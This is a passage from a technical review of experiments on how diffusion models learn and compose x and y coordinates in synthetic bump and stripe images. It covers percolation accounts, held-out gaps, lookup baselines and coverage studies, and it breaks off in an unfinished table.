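The models usually placed y more accurately than x, though the data contained far fewer y values. The order of the sheet improved together for both coordinates, so the models did not learn x first. Overall performance also suffered. The workshop paper treats this as a possible sign of a coupled representation. Its abstract on the conference site goes further, concluding that simple diffusion models "cannot learn efficient representations" that split the task into x and y. Within months, Liang and colleagues reported nearly orthogonal codes for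 x and y, this time using evenly spaced data on a wrapped canvas, and called the representation factorized.

The two findings are compatible because how fast a network learns two factors is separate from how it stores them. A factorized code can improve at the same rate for both factors. One reason to expect this is that the network can't get either coordinate reliably right until it draws exactly one bump. A coupled code can also be more precise for one coordinate than the other. For example, if each unit responded to bumps in a tall, narrow patch of the canvas, the units' activity would give x precisely and y only roughly, but every unit would still respond to a combination of the two.

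It is also unclear whether a factorized learner should have learned x first. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) reports an experiment that varied the contrast between red and blue objects and the size difference between large and small ones, then counted the training steps until a diffusion model drew an untrained combination with 80% accuracy. The model learned a factor faster when its values produced larger pixel differences. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) derives a similar dependence in a simplified theory. Moving a bump one pixel to the right changes the image exactly as much as moving it one pixel down, whatever the spacing of the training grid. By this measure x and y are equally easy to learn, so a factorized learner could well learn them at the same rate.

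The better accuracy for y could also simply result from the uneven spacing of the training values. In the stronger test, each y value occurs in 320 training images and each x value in only 32. If the network treats values somewhat like categories, as Liang and colleagues later proposed, it would have ten times as many examples of each y value as of each x value, and a tenth as many y values to tell apart. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, but the possibility makes the result weak evidence for coupling.

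### Bumps as overlapping discs

In the later paper, Liang and colleagues tried to explain why a network needs a certain amount of data before an ordered sheet forms. They used percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how randomly placed points join into clusters. The clusters stay small until the density of points reaches a critical value, above which one cluster spans the whole system.

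The simplest case is an endlessly branching tree on which every point has $z$ neighbours and is present with probability $p$. A path that reaches a point can continue to $z-1$ new ones, so it keeps going if, on average, at least one of them is present. The critical probability is therefore $1/(z-1)$, as *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) notes. It falls as the number of neighbours grows, from one half with three neighbours to one tenth with eleven.

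For the spot images, Liang and colleagues treat each bump as a disc and link two discs if they overlap enough. They hypothesize that the network can learn how positions relate only if enough of the training bumps belong to one cluster of linked discs. If the bumps form separate clusters, the images contain no information about where one cluster lies relative to another.

To measure the overlap, they invert the images so that the bumps have high values and the background is zero. For two inverted images $a$ and $b$, it is

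$$\text{overlap}(a,b) = \frac{\lVert\sqrt{a\cdot b}\rVert_2}{\lVert a\rVert_2} \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{16\,\sigma^2}\right)$$

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel and $\delta$ is the distance between the centres. The approximation ignores the effects of pixelation. Identical bumps have an overlap of 1. Liang and colleagues count two bumps as linked if their overlap exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.005 in their main simulation.

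Suppose three bumps with σ = 0.5 lie in the same row, at x = 10, 14 and 20. The bumps at 10 and 14 are linked, with an overlap of 0.018, but the overlap between 14 and 20 is only 0.0001, so the third bump is not linked to the others. Either more data or wider bumps can link all three. Adding a bump at 17 works because it has an overlap of 0.105 with each of its neighbours. Widening the original three bumps to σ = 1 would also raise the overlap between 14 and 20 to 0.105.

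The simulation starts with the 1,024 positions of a grid with spacing 1, keeps a random share λ of them and finds the share of the kept bumps that belong to the largest cluster. Solving the overlap formula for $\delta$ gives the greatest distance at which two bumps are linked. Standard results for grids then give a rough estimate of the critical λ:

| Bump width σ | Linked up to (threshold 0.005) | Critical λ | Linked up to (threshold 0.05) | Critical λ |
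|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 pixels | none | 0.7 pixels | none |
| 0.3 | 2.8 pixels | 20% | 2.1 pixels | 29% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 pixels | 6% | 3.5 pixels | 12% |
| 1.0 | 9.2 pixels | 2% | 6.9 pixels | 3% |

The estimates hold for an infinite grid. With σ = 0.1, even adjacent bumps do not link, so no large cluster forms at any λ. Liang and colleagues found the same in their simulation.

### Training at different widths and densities

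Liang and colleagues then trained models on the same kind of data. To limit the role of chance, they drew one sequence of nested samples, in which the positions for λ = 0.2 include all those for λ = 0.1, and so on. They used the same positions for every bump width and trained every model for the same number of batches.

Narrower bumps were generally harder to learn from the same number of images, as the percolation account predicts. The workshop paper found no strong relation between bump width and performance, but its models trained on complete grids. By the estimates above, a complete grid with spacing 1 is far past the critical density for every width from 0.3 up, so the account predicts that width should matter little there, but should matter when much of the grid is missing.

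Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Liang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.005 because it best matched the results of the trained models, so the match is not independent support. For the actual training samples, they show a simulation with a threshold of 0.05, ten times as high. Whatever the threshold, the linking distance is proportional to σ, so the critical λ should be roughly proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, and halving the width should require about four times as many bumps. Liang and colleagues compare only the direction of this effect.

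This ratio would be hard to measure with Liang and colleagues' data, because accuracy varied widely, especially at σ = 0.3 and 0.5. One cause they give is that the transition is gradual, which is normal in small systems. Tong explains that the share of points in the largest cluster jumps abruptly only in an infinite system and follows an S-shaped curve in a finite one. But a gradual transition cannot make accuracy fall when data are added, because the samples are nested and a dataset that forms one large cluster still does so after more bumps are added. Liang and colleagues accept that unstable training must account for part of the variation. They suggest that small separate clusters make training less stable, in which case percolation would still affect accuracy indirectly, but they have not tested this.

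The accuracy scores also mix trained and untrained positions, because the test covers the whole grid. A model that had only memorized its training images would score about 80% at λ = 0.8, so a high score at a high density does not by itself show that the network has learned how positions relate. Separate scores for the missing positions would be more informative. Training loss cannot replace them, because it rose in proportion to the number of training images even as the representation improved.

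### Spots one pixel wide

The clearest mismatch is at σ = 0.1, where the simulation never connects the bumps, yet models learned them at λ = 0.8 and 0.9. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise in diffusion training, which they say smears the bumps and increases their effective width. As evidence, they show a generated bump that is wider than the original.

The generated bump shows that the network's output is blurred, but the noise added in training is unlikely to be the cause. With σ = 0.1 and a centre on a whole pixel, the spot is a single black pixel, so two images with different centres differ in two pixels however far apart the spots are. The noise is independent for each pixel, so it does not spread a spot into neighbouring pixels or make adjacent spots more alike than distant ones.

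The network must therefore learn which positions are neighbours from something other than overlap between the images. It may learn this from the condition, whose smooth encoding gives x = 15 and x = 16 more similar codes than x = 15 and x = 30. Its convolutional filters are another possible source, since they combine adjacent pixels and could also produce the blur. Shuffling the position labels, so that neighbouring spots no longer had similar conditions, would show how much the condition contributes. If it contributes a lot, overlap between images is helpful but not necessary.

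The disc model also does not explain why factorization emerges, although Liang and colleagues present percolation as a reason for it. The model links bumps based only on the distance between their centres, without treating x and y separately. Two bumps with the same x at opposite ends of the canvas therefore have no direct link, even though they share a factor. The model might explain why a sheet holds together, but the same explanation would apply to a single two-dimensional map of the canvas, which is not factorized.

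### Other accounts of sudden learning

Accuracy can jump without a sudden change in the data or the network. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on images with three factors (shape, colour and size) and scored each generated image by multiplying the probabilities that each factor was correct. When each probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.125 to 0.73, so steady progress on every factor looks like a late jump in the combined score. Okawa and colleagues observed these jumps over training time, but the same arithmetic applies to the experiments in which Liang and colleagues varied the amount of data.

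The score for bumps multiplies only two factors, so the effect is milder, but the score's one-pixel tolerance adds to the effect. Reducing the typical error from ten pixels to two barely raises the score, and almost all of the gain comes when the error then falls from two pixels to half a pixel. The bumps in phase B approached their targets gradually, so some of the suddenness could come from the scoring. Plotting the average distance from the target would avoid both the multiplication and the tolerance.

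Percolation has also appeared in work on other networks. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports that early in training, neurons with correlated activity join into one giant cluster. This transition comes earlier at higher learning rates and fades in larger models. The result concerns links between neurons, so it isn't evidence for or against the idea that training images must overlap.

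*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer parallel and a more precise test. They trained transformers on an artificial language in which each entity can have only certain properties. They represent entities and properties as points in a graph, with a link between each pair that occurs in training. If "man" occurs with "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" occurs with "walk", a path connects "lawyer" to "stoic" even though the two never occur together. A large cluster forms once the number of links reaches about $\sqrt{|E|\,|K|}$, for $|E|$ entities and $|K|$ properties. With $|E|$ fixed, the model should therefore start to generalize after an amount of training proportional to $\sqrt{|K|}$.

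Lubana and colleagues observed this when they measured whether the model gave entities permitted properties. But in another task, unscrambling sentences, the onset grew as $|K|^{1.5}$, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. They have no explanation for this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still presents the link between percolation and new abilities as a supposition. It contrasts this with a simplified attention model in which theorists can derive the change from memorizing to generalizing.

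If the network separates x from y, the same kind of graph suits the bumps better than the disc model does. Its points would be the 32 values of x and the 32 values of y, and each training image would link one x to one y. A large cluster would begin to form at about $\sqrt{32 \times 32} = 32$ randomly chosen images, or 3% of the grid, and about 125 images would usually leave at most one value without a link. Bump width does not affect this graph, but in the disc model it determines how much data the network needs. The finding that narrow bumps are harder to learn therefore supports the disc model, although the success with one-pixel spots is evidence against it.

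## Producing combinations that training left out

The percolation experiments combined trained and untrained positions in a single accuracy score. To test composition and interpolation, Liang and colleagues removed whole regions of the training data and scored the held-out images separately.

### A cross-shaped gap

The main experiment of Liang and colleagues uses sums of stripes, the images in which a vertical and a horizontal line cross at (x, y). They left out every image whose x or y lies between 13 and 19 and trained a model on the rest. The gap is about 6 pixels wide, roughly the width of a stripe. At the default spacing it removes about a third of the 102,400 images. The remaining centres form four separate blocks, one in each corner of the canvas:

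| | x below 13 | x from 13 to 19 | x above 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y below 13** | trained | vertical arm | trained |
| **y from 13 to 19** | horizontal arm | intersection | horizontal arm |
| **y above 19** | trained | vertical arm | trained |

Only the x value is new in the vertical arm, only the y value is new in the horizontal arm, and both are new in the intersection. Liang and colleagues measured the accuracy of x and y separately in each part.

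### Four possible outcomes

Take the request (16, 5), which lies in the vertical arm. No training image has a vertical line at x = 16, but many have a horizontal line at y = 5. Liang and colleagues predicted what a model would do in each part of the gap, depending on which of the two abilities it has:

| The model can | Arms of the gap | Intersection | Result for (16, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither compose nor interpolate | low accuracy | low accuracy | a cross in the wrong place |
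| interpolate only | high accuracy | high accuracy | a correct cross |
| compose only | familiar coordinate right, new one wrong | both coordinates wrong | horizontal line at y = 5, vertical line in the wrong column |
| compose and interpolate | high accuracy | high accuracy | a correct cross |

A model that can only interpolate would still succeed throughout the gap, because the whole gap lies between trained centres. Using a single two-dimensional map of the canvas, it could interpolate (16, 5) from (12, 5) and (20, 5), and (16, 16) from (12, 12) and (20, 20), without separating x from y. It would produce the same images as a model that also separates x from y, so this experiment cannot distinguish the two, as Liang and colleagues point out.

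The trained model matched the "compose only" row. It placed y accurately but x poorly in the vertical arm, x accurately but y poorly in the horizontal arm, and both poorly in the intersection. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model composes, since it gets one coordinate right regardless of the other's value, but that its ability to interpolate is limited.

### A lookup would give the same pattern

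The experiment is good evidence that the model interpolates poorly across a gap of this width, but much weaker evidence about composition. Every request in the three parts of the gap contains a new value, so all three parts test interpolation.

The pattern also doesn't require composition. Suppose a program simply returned the nearest training image. For (16, 5), the nearest centres are (12.9, 5) and (19.1, 5), because any change in y would only add to the distance. The program would therefore get y right and x wrong. For (16, 16), it would have to return the corner of one of the trained blocks, such as (12.9, 12.9), and get both wrong. Over all whole-number requests in the gap, its scores would be:

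| Part of the gap | x correct | y correct |
|---|---|---|
| vertical arm | 29% | 100% |
| horizontal arm | 100% | 29% |
| intersection | 29% | 29% |

(The 29% comes from requests at 13 and 19, two of the seven missing whole numbers, which are close enough to a trained value to pass.)

This program neither composes nor interpolates, yet it produces the pattern that Liang and colleagues predicted for a model that composes. Their prediction of low accuracy on both coordinates applies only to a model whose output breaks down completely on a new value. The experiment rules out such a breakdown. But a model with separate codes for x and y that used the nearest x from training would draw the same image as the lookup program, so we cannot tell from the scores in the gap which of the two the network resembles.

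A familiar factor doesn't always stay correct beside a new one. Sethi and colleagues trained models on pairs of factors, then moved one of the two outside its trained range. When the size or angle was out of range, the models still placed every object correctly. When the position was out of range, size accuracy fell to 8.9% and angle accuracy to 54.4%, even though the sizes and angles were familiar. These requests go beyond the trained range, whereas those of Liang and colleagues fall in a gap within it, so the two results don't conflict. But Sethi and colleagues' results show that specifying each factor as a separate number in the condition doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar value of one will leave the others correct in the image.

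### Square gaps

Liang and colleagues report a proper test of composition in an appendix. They cut a square of width W out of the data, either in the centre or in a corner, and varied W. Even a square 16 pixels wide, half the width of the canvas, leaves every x in training with at least half of the y values. They ran the test on bumps as well as sums of stripes:

| | Central square | Corner square |
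|---|---|---|
| **Bumps** | accuracy falls slowly as W grows | accuracy falls quickly |
| **Sums of stripes** | accuracy stays relatively high | accuracy stays relatively high |

The corner result for sums of stripes is the best evidence of composition among these experiments, because a model could not fill a missing corner by interpolating on a two-dimensional map. A lookup program would fail everywhere in the missing corner except along its edge.

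The bumps are a different matter. A model that combines a known x with a known y should not care how wide the square is, since it knows all the values at every width tested. The decline suggests that the model relies on training bumps close to the requested one. To see how far this could explain the results, suppose that a model draws a bump correctly only within $r$ pixels of the trained area. For squares at least $2r$ wide, the share of the missing bumps that it gets right is

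$$\text{centre: } 1-\left(1-\frac{2r}{W}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{corner: } 1-\left(1-\frac{r}{W}\right)^2$$

With a reach of 2 pixels, this gives:

| Width of the square | Central square | Corner square |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 100% | 75% |
| 8 pixels | 75% | 44% |
| 12 pixels | 56% | 31% |
| 16 pixels | 44% | 23% |

A corner square is as hard for this model as a central square of twice the width. Purely local generalization, with no composition, would therefore make accuracy decline slowly in the centre and quickly in the corner. The scoring program's fallback to the centroid may also have raised the scores for small central squares. Liang and colleagues could test the local explanation with their existing data by plotting the corner accuracies against twice the width. If that curve coincides with the one for central squares, the bump model has probably learned little more than how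 to extend the trained area by a few pixels.

Liang and colleagues (2025) found a similarly limited reach in networks that were not diffusion models. Some of the networks could draw bumps just inside a block left out of training, where the bumps overlapped with the trained area, but all of them largely failed further in.

### Why sums are easier to compose than products

Sums of stripes have a property that makes missing combinations easy to construct. Suppose training leaves out the top right corner, and the request is (28, 4). The training data still contain crosses at (28, 20), (10, 4) and (10, 20). Write $I(x, y)$ for the darkness of an image, from 0 for white to 1 for black. Each image is the sum of a vertical stripe that depends only on x and a horizontal stripe that depends only on y, so

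$$I(28, 4) = I(28, 20) + I(10, 4) - I(10, 20)$$

The unwanted stripes at x = 10 and y = 20 cancel, which leaves exactly the requested cross. The same sum fails for bumps:

| Pixel | Requested cross | Sum of three crosses | Requested bump | Sum of three bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (28, 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (28, 20) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (10, 4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (10, 20) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

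A network that could only add and subtract memorized images would thus draw every missing cross correctly, but for a missing bump it would draw two bumps, both in the wrong place. The success with crosses is therefore also limited evidence about the network's internal activity. If a network blended many memorized crosses, some with the requested x and others with the requested y, the result would be darkest at the right point and would pass the test.

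Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove a general version of this limit. They study kernel models, which answer a request by adding up the training examples, each weighted according to its similarity to the request. Very wide neural networks can behave approximately like this. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two requests depends only on how many factor values they share. With two factors, the model's output for a trained pair then has the form

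$$f(x, y) = f_1(x) + f_2(y) + f_{12}(x, y)$$

The last term is specific to each pair, which lets the model fit any training data. For a pair that training left out, this term is missing and the output is just $f_1(x) + f_2(y)$. Applied to each pixel, the theorem means that such a model can in principle draw a missing cross, whose pixels are sums of this form, but not a missing bump, even if it reproduces every training bump perfectly.

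Sums do not guarantee correct answers for new pairs either. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a "memorization leak", in which the model learns the right rule but stores part of each training answer in the pair-specific term. That part is missing when the model answers a new pair.

The theorem treats factor values as unordered categories, whereas the diffusion model receives a smooth encoding of position. If neighbouring values overlap somewhat and distant ones do not, a model of this kind could compose crosses everywhere but bumps only near the trained area, which is what the four square tests found. Liang and colleagues describe the network's code similarly, as categories with some overlap between neighbours. Separate codes for x and y may therefore be enough for sums of stripes but not for bumps.

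### Other reasons for the difference

The network's architecture also affects whether it can compose sums. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on pictures of two balls that moved only up and down, so each picture was the sum of two parts, one for each ball. The training data left out the quarter of combinations with both balls in the upper half, the equivalent of a large corner square. An additive decoder, which has to draw each ball separately and add the results, could produce the missing pictures, but an ordinary decoder could not. On those pictures, the network's internal code matched the true heights of the balls with a score of 89.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for the ordinary one.

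The U-Net of Liang and colleagues was not designed to be additive, but it still generated the crosses left out of training. One likely reason is that it received x and y as labels, whereas the autoencoders had to learn the two heights from the pictures.

Lachapelle and colleagues also note that a logarithm turns a product into a sum. The logarithm of a bump's darkness is a term for x plus a term for y, so the three-image sum above would work on logarithms. In practice, the pixel values do not contain the necessary information, because one grey level is about 0.004, while the darkness sixteen pixels from the centre of a bump with σ = 1 is $e^{-64}$, or about $10^{-28}$.

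The network therefore has to do the multiplication, or something like it, internally. It could simply draw both stripes and keep only their overlap. If $g$ and $h$ are the darkness of the two stripes, then $\max(0,\ g + h - 1)$ is 1 at the crossing and 0 along the arms. Liang and colleagues (2025) found signs of this sequence in a network that had learned to compose bumps once they added single stripes to its training data. Units in its early layers responded to stripes, and units in later layers to single spots. A bump thus needs a step that a cross does not, and a model trained only on bumps outside a missing region has no examples of that step inside the region.

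Crosses have another advantage, unrelated to addition. Their arms run across the whole canvas, so many training images have dark pixels in the missing corner. With bumps, the pixels deep inside that corner are white in every training image, and a network can reduce its training error by learning to leave them white. The published comparison cannot separate this effect from that of addition, because crosses differ from bumps in both respects. Training on images that also have a local shape in the corner, independent of the requested position, would separate the two effects. A second bump placed at random, for example, would darken the corner pixels in training, but the network would still have to learn the product.

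### Scattered gaps

Some diffusion models can learn products. An image of a coloured shape is such a product, because the shape determines which pixels to fill and the colour determines what to fill them with. Sethi and colleagues trained models on about three quarters of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours. The models got both the shape and the colour right in every sample of the missing combinations. The kind of kernel model that Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse could not represent these images exactly, so trained networks can apparently go beyond its limits.

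Sethi and colleagues tested eight pairs of factors at this coverage. These are the accuracies on missing combinations:

| Pair | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| colour and shape | 100% | 100% |
| colour and position | 100% | 100% |
| position and shape | 100% | 100% |
| position and rotation | 100% | 100% |
| position and size | 100% | 99.7% |
| colour and count | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| size and shape | 72.3% | 93.7% |
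| shape and count | 46.4% (count) | 10.0% (shape) |

In the failures with shape and count, most images showed objects that touched and merged, so the scoring program could no longer separate them.

Removing a corner square 16 pixels wide also leaves a coverage of 75%, but it is a much harder test because the missing combinations form one solid block. Sethi and colleagues drew their training combinations from all over the grid, so the missing ones were scattered among them. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference with convolutional networks, which did far better on scattered positions than on a missing quadrant.

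Models compose sums of stripes well, even when training leaves out a whole corner of the combinations. They also compose most pairs of factors well when the missing combinations are scattered. For bumps, however, the square gaps give little evidence that models compose more than a short distance from the training data.

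## How few combined examples are enough

In the cross-shaped gap, the model failed on coordinates missing from its training data. Liang and colleagues then added those coordinates back one at a time, as single stripes, but still left out every cross centred in the gap. A vertical stripe at x = 16 shows the network where x = 16 lies, but not what a cross looks like there. With the stripes, every x and every y occurs in training, so generating a cross centred in the gap tests composition rather than interpolation.

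### Stripes from a two-number condition

The network always receives two numbers, x and y, but a single stripe has only one coordinate. Liang and colleagues solved this by enlarging the range of the labels. The two numbers now cover a 44 × 44 area, and the image shows only a 32 × 32 window onto it. If the window sits in the middle, a frame 6 pixels wide surrounds it. Every label still stands for a cross, and the position of its centre determines what appears in the image:

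| Centre of the cross | What the image shows |
|---|---|
| inside the window | both stripes and their crossing |
| in the frame, above or below the window | the vertical stripe |
| in the frame, left or right of the window | the horizontal stripe |
| in a corner of the frame | nothing |

A lone vertical stripe at x = 16 is a cross whose horizontal stripe lies off the canvas. One formula generates all the images, and the condition keeps its usual form.

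The stripes are blurred, so the separation is imperfect. A horizontal stripe centred one pixel beyond the edge still darkens the outermost row of pixels by 99 grey levels out of 255. The darkening falls to 47 levels at two pixels, 13 at three and 2 at four, and the stripe disappears from five pixels onward. Labels close to the window therefore produce images with a partly visible crossing. Liang and colleagues removed these images when they wanted a training set of pure stripes.

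### Stripes alone are not enough

They compared three training sets:

| Training data | Crosses requested in the gap |
|---|---|
| crosses outside the gap | familiar coordinate right, new coordinate mostly wrong |
| pure stripes | one stripe in the right place, the other missing |
| crosses outside the gap and stripes | both coordinates right throughout the gap |

The model trained on pure stripes scored fairly well on y but not on x. A lone horizontal stripe would score this way under the scoring rule because it is equally dark along its whole length, so its darkest pixel gives the correct y but matches x only by chance.

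In the vertical arm of the gap, the model got y right and x wrong, so it was not just returning the nearest training image. For the request (16, 5), the nearest pure-stripe label lies above the window and belongs to the vertical stripe at x = 16, so a lookup program would get x right and y wrong.

The failure is surprising, because adding two memorized stripe images would produce any missing cross. The diffusion model evidently does not add stripes by default, and has to learn from examples that two can appear together. Liang and colleagues conclude that for full composition, the training data must cover the whole range of each factor and include some combined examples.

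### Partly visible crossings

Very incomplete examples can be enough. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a model on the stripes and the rim images, with no complete crosses. It drew crosses at least as accurately as the model trained on many complete ones.

A rim image shows one full stripe and the faded edge of another, with a darker patch where they overlap. If the second stripe is centred one pixel outside the window, the darkest pixel reaches 89% of full black. The network can learn from such images that two stripes may appear together and that their darkness adds where they overlap. It then applies both rules in the middle of the canvas, up to 16 pixels from the nearest example.

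The rim images are probably not rare, however, though each shows little of the crossing. In a frame 6 pixels wide, labels up to four pixels from the window leave a visible trace of the second stripe. With labels spaced one pixel apart, this applies to 512 of the 768 labels that would otherwise show a single stripe.

### From crosses to spots

Liang and colleagues repeated the test with bumps instead of crosses, keeping the stripes and the gap. The model placed up to 70% of the bumps in the gap correctly.

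This version is harder. A bump centred in the frame would be invisible, so the formula for the other images no longer gives the single stripes. At the edge of the window, the correct image changes abruptly from a full-length line to a small spot. The stripes don't show that two coordinates inside the window should produce a spot rather than a cross. The network can learn this rule only from the bumps, so some combined examples are logically necessary.

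Models trained with only 20% of the bumps outside the gap did about as well as those trained with all of them. At the default spacing of 0.1 pixels, 20% is still about 13,500 images, and each x value occurs with about 50 different y values.

### Fixed share or fixed number

Liang and colleagues also measured how the amount of data a model needs grows with the image width N, since even a small share of a dataset can be a very large number of images. They left out a central square containing 20% of the bumps, then trained models on varying shares of the rest, with and without stripes. For each width, they recorded how much data a model needed to reach 60% accuracy. This amount grew in proportion to N² without stripes and in proportion to N with them.

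A model that needs a fixed share of all N² positions must see each x paired with more values of y as the canvas grows. If the number of positions it needs grows only linearly with N, the number of y values needed for each x stays the same.

The number of stripes grows linearly by design, because a frame of fixed width around the window contains 24N + 144 whole-number positions. The experimental finding is that the number of additional bumps needed grows no faster than linearly. Pure memorization would also produce the quadratic curve if the score covers the whole canvas, because a model that knew only its training positions would need to train on a fixed share of all positions to reach 60%.

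Liang and colleagues describe the savings as exponential, which fits only growth in the number of factors. With two factors, the ratio of combinations to single values is N/2, which grows only in proportion to the width. The experiments varied N but always used two factors, so they did not test whether the savings grow exponentially.

### Decoders that add stripes by themselves

In 2025, Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with decoders, networks that turn the two coordinates into an image in a single pass, without noise. Their main decoder is a convolutional network with about 315,000 parameters that produces 28 × 28 images. To request a single stripe, they set the other coordinate to −1. There are only 2N such stripes, N vertical and N horizontal.

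| | Diffusion model (2024) | Decoder (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Region left out | central square | corner |
| Accuracy required | 60% | 90% |
| Data needed, bumps alone | grows as N² | grows as N³ |
| Data needed, bumps and stripes | grows as N | about 7N bumps and 2N stripes |
| Trained on stripes alone | draws one stripe | draws both, as a cross |

On the 28-pixel canvas, 7N is 196 bump images and 2N is 56 stripe images. The bumps cover a quarter of the 784 whole-number positions, or seven y values for each x.

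The cubic growth for bumps alone means that the bumps must lie closer together on a larger canvas, since the area grows only as N². This could happen if the missing corner grows with the canvas while the bumps keep their width, because the decoder would then have to generalize over a distance of more bump widths. The two studies used different thresholds, regions and networks, so we can infer little about diffusion models themselves from the difference between N² and N³. Both found that the requirement grows only linearly with stripes added.

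The results in the last row of the table conflict. The decoder drew crosses in the missing corner after training on stripes alone, though no training image contained two stripes. Adding more bumps to the training set gradually turned its crosses into spots. Liang and colleagues attribute the benefit of stripes to the pixel-like internal code that training on them produces.

### Why a diffusion model might omit a stripe

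One possible reason is that the two studies encode a missing coordinate differently. In one of the decoders' codes, each coordinate activates a small group of neighbouring units in a row. A coordinate of −1 lies just beyond the end of the row and activates almost nothing. The input for a cross is roughly the sum of the inputs for its two stripes, so even a simple network might output the sum of the two images. The diffusion model encodes every coordinate with sines and cosines, which give an off-canvas position as strong a signal as any other, so the condition for a cross is not the sum of the familiar conditions for its two stripes.

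The repeated steps of diffusion may also contribute. At each step the network receives the partly finished image, which never contains two stripes when the training set has only single-stripe images. Once one stripe starts to appear, the network may remove traces of the other as if they were noise. Examining the network's estimates of the finished image at high noise levels could test this. If both stripes appear early and one fades later, the steps are responsible. Training a diffusion model with the decoder's code for missing coordinates would test the first explanation.

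Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, found a related failure in a different set-up. They trained one diffusion model on a base group of images, a group with one change and a group with another change. To combine the changes, they added the model's noise estimates for the two changed groups and subtracted its estimate for the base group. The model never received a condition for the combination.

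One experiment used images of rooms, and the changes added a couch or a framed painting. In the first version, the base group had equal shares of empty rooms, rooms with only a couch, rooms with only a painting, and rooms with both. About half of the images in each changed group contained both objects, and the combined samples usually did too. In the second version, almost all rooms in the base group were empty, so almost every image in the changed groups contained a single object, and the combined samples often showed only a couch or only a painting. When a coffee table replaced the painting, both objects had to fit on the floor, and in the second version they never appeared together.

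Soiffer and colleagues traced the problem to the learned noise estimates, which are unreliable for images unlike any in training. They checked this on simple two-dimensional distributions with known exact estimates. With 10,000 training samples and changes that affected separate dimensions, the learned estimates gave 3.5 times the error of the exact ones for combinations outside the training data, and 2.1 times for combinations inside it.

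A cross lies outside a training set of pure stripes in the same sense, and its stripes overlap. This fits the rim result, because partly visible crossings would train the network on images that contain two stripes. The parallel is only suggestive, though, because Soiffer and colleagues combined estimates during generation, while Liang and colleagues gave the network both coordinates at once.

### Coverage without isolated factors

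A stripe shows one factor without the other, but many pairs of factors have no equivalent training image. For example, a picture can hardly show a circle's size without also showing its position. Sethi and colleagues therefore tested how many combinations a model needs when every training image shows both factors.

The experiment on size and position used 100 combinations of five radii and 20 positions. Models trained on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the combinations then had to generate the rest. They placed at least 99.8% of the circles correctly at every level. Size accuracy was 46.3% when the models trained on 25% of the combinations, 96.0% at 50% and 99.7% at 75%.

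The same coverage can mean quite different numbers of partners. The next table shows the four pairs that include position, with the average number of partners per position at each coverage and the accuracy of the other factor on unseen combinations:

| Factor paired with position | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| angle (4 values) | 1 partner: 5.6% | 2 partners: 73.8% | 3 partners: 100% |
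| shape (4 values) | 1 partner: 12.9% | 2 partners: 54.6% | 3 partners: 100% |
| size (5 values) | 1.25 partners: 46.3% | 2.5 partners: 96.0% | 3.75 partners: 99.7% |
| colour (8 values) | 2 partners: 97.4% | 4 partners: 100% | 6 partners: 100% |

(The true numbers of partners are slightly higher, because Sethi and colleagues added a combination for each value that the random draw had missed.)

Accuracy is low when each position is paired with about one value of the other factor in training, and nearly perfect when it is paired with three or more. A likely reason is that with only one value, the position determines the other factor. If every training image at a certain position shows a triangle, the network can draw those images correctly without using the shape label, and it would then draw a triangle there even when given the label for a square. The accuracies of 5.6% and 12.9% fit this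 explanation because both are well below the 25% expected from a random choice among four values, though malformed objects could also have lowered them.

Some pairs of factors don't follow this pattern. With colour and count, about 38% of images had the right number of objects at both 25% and 50% coverage, and 97.4% did at 75%. With shape and count, objects often merged, and higher coverage did not improve accuracy on either factor.

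### More combinations or more copies

In these experiments each combination had the same number of images, so models with higher coverage also had more images and more training steps. Sethi and colleagues removed this confound for colour and shape by fixing the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images and dividing it among 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose with the number of combinations in training, even though each one then had fewer images. Tripling the total while keeping the combinations the same did not consistently improve accuracy. Training on 24 combinations with 208 images each gave higher accuracy than training on 8 with 1,875 each.

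Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained classifiers to name two factors in each picture. Accuracy on new combinations improved when the training data included more values of the factors and more combinations of them, but not when it only included more images of the same combinations.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained diffusion models on rendered scenes with two factors of ten values each, for example the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube. When they removed combinations but kept the total number of images about the same, accuracy on the missing combinations fell, in agreement with Sethi and colleagues. Their results differed in that this accuracy also rose when they increased the total from 10,000 to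 100,000 images.

The two findings are compatible if "more images" means different things in the two papers. In the colour and shape data of Sethi and colleagues, images of the same combination differ only in details such as noise and slight shifts of colour. In the scenes of Jeong and colleagues, the sphere and the cube also change position between images, so additional images of a black sphere and a blue cube are evidence that the colours don't depend on the layout. Extra images may help when they vary something the condition does not specify, and may do little when they are near-duplicates.

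### How many partners a value needs

Sethi and colleagues also varied the number of shapes and colours, with about 15,000 images in every case. A sample counted as correct only if both factors were right:

| Shapes × colours | Coverage | Colours per shape | Shapes per colour | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
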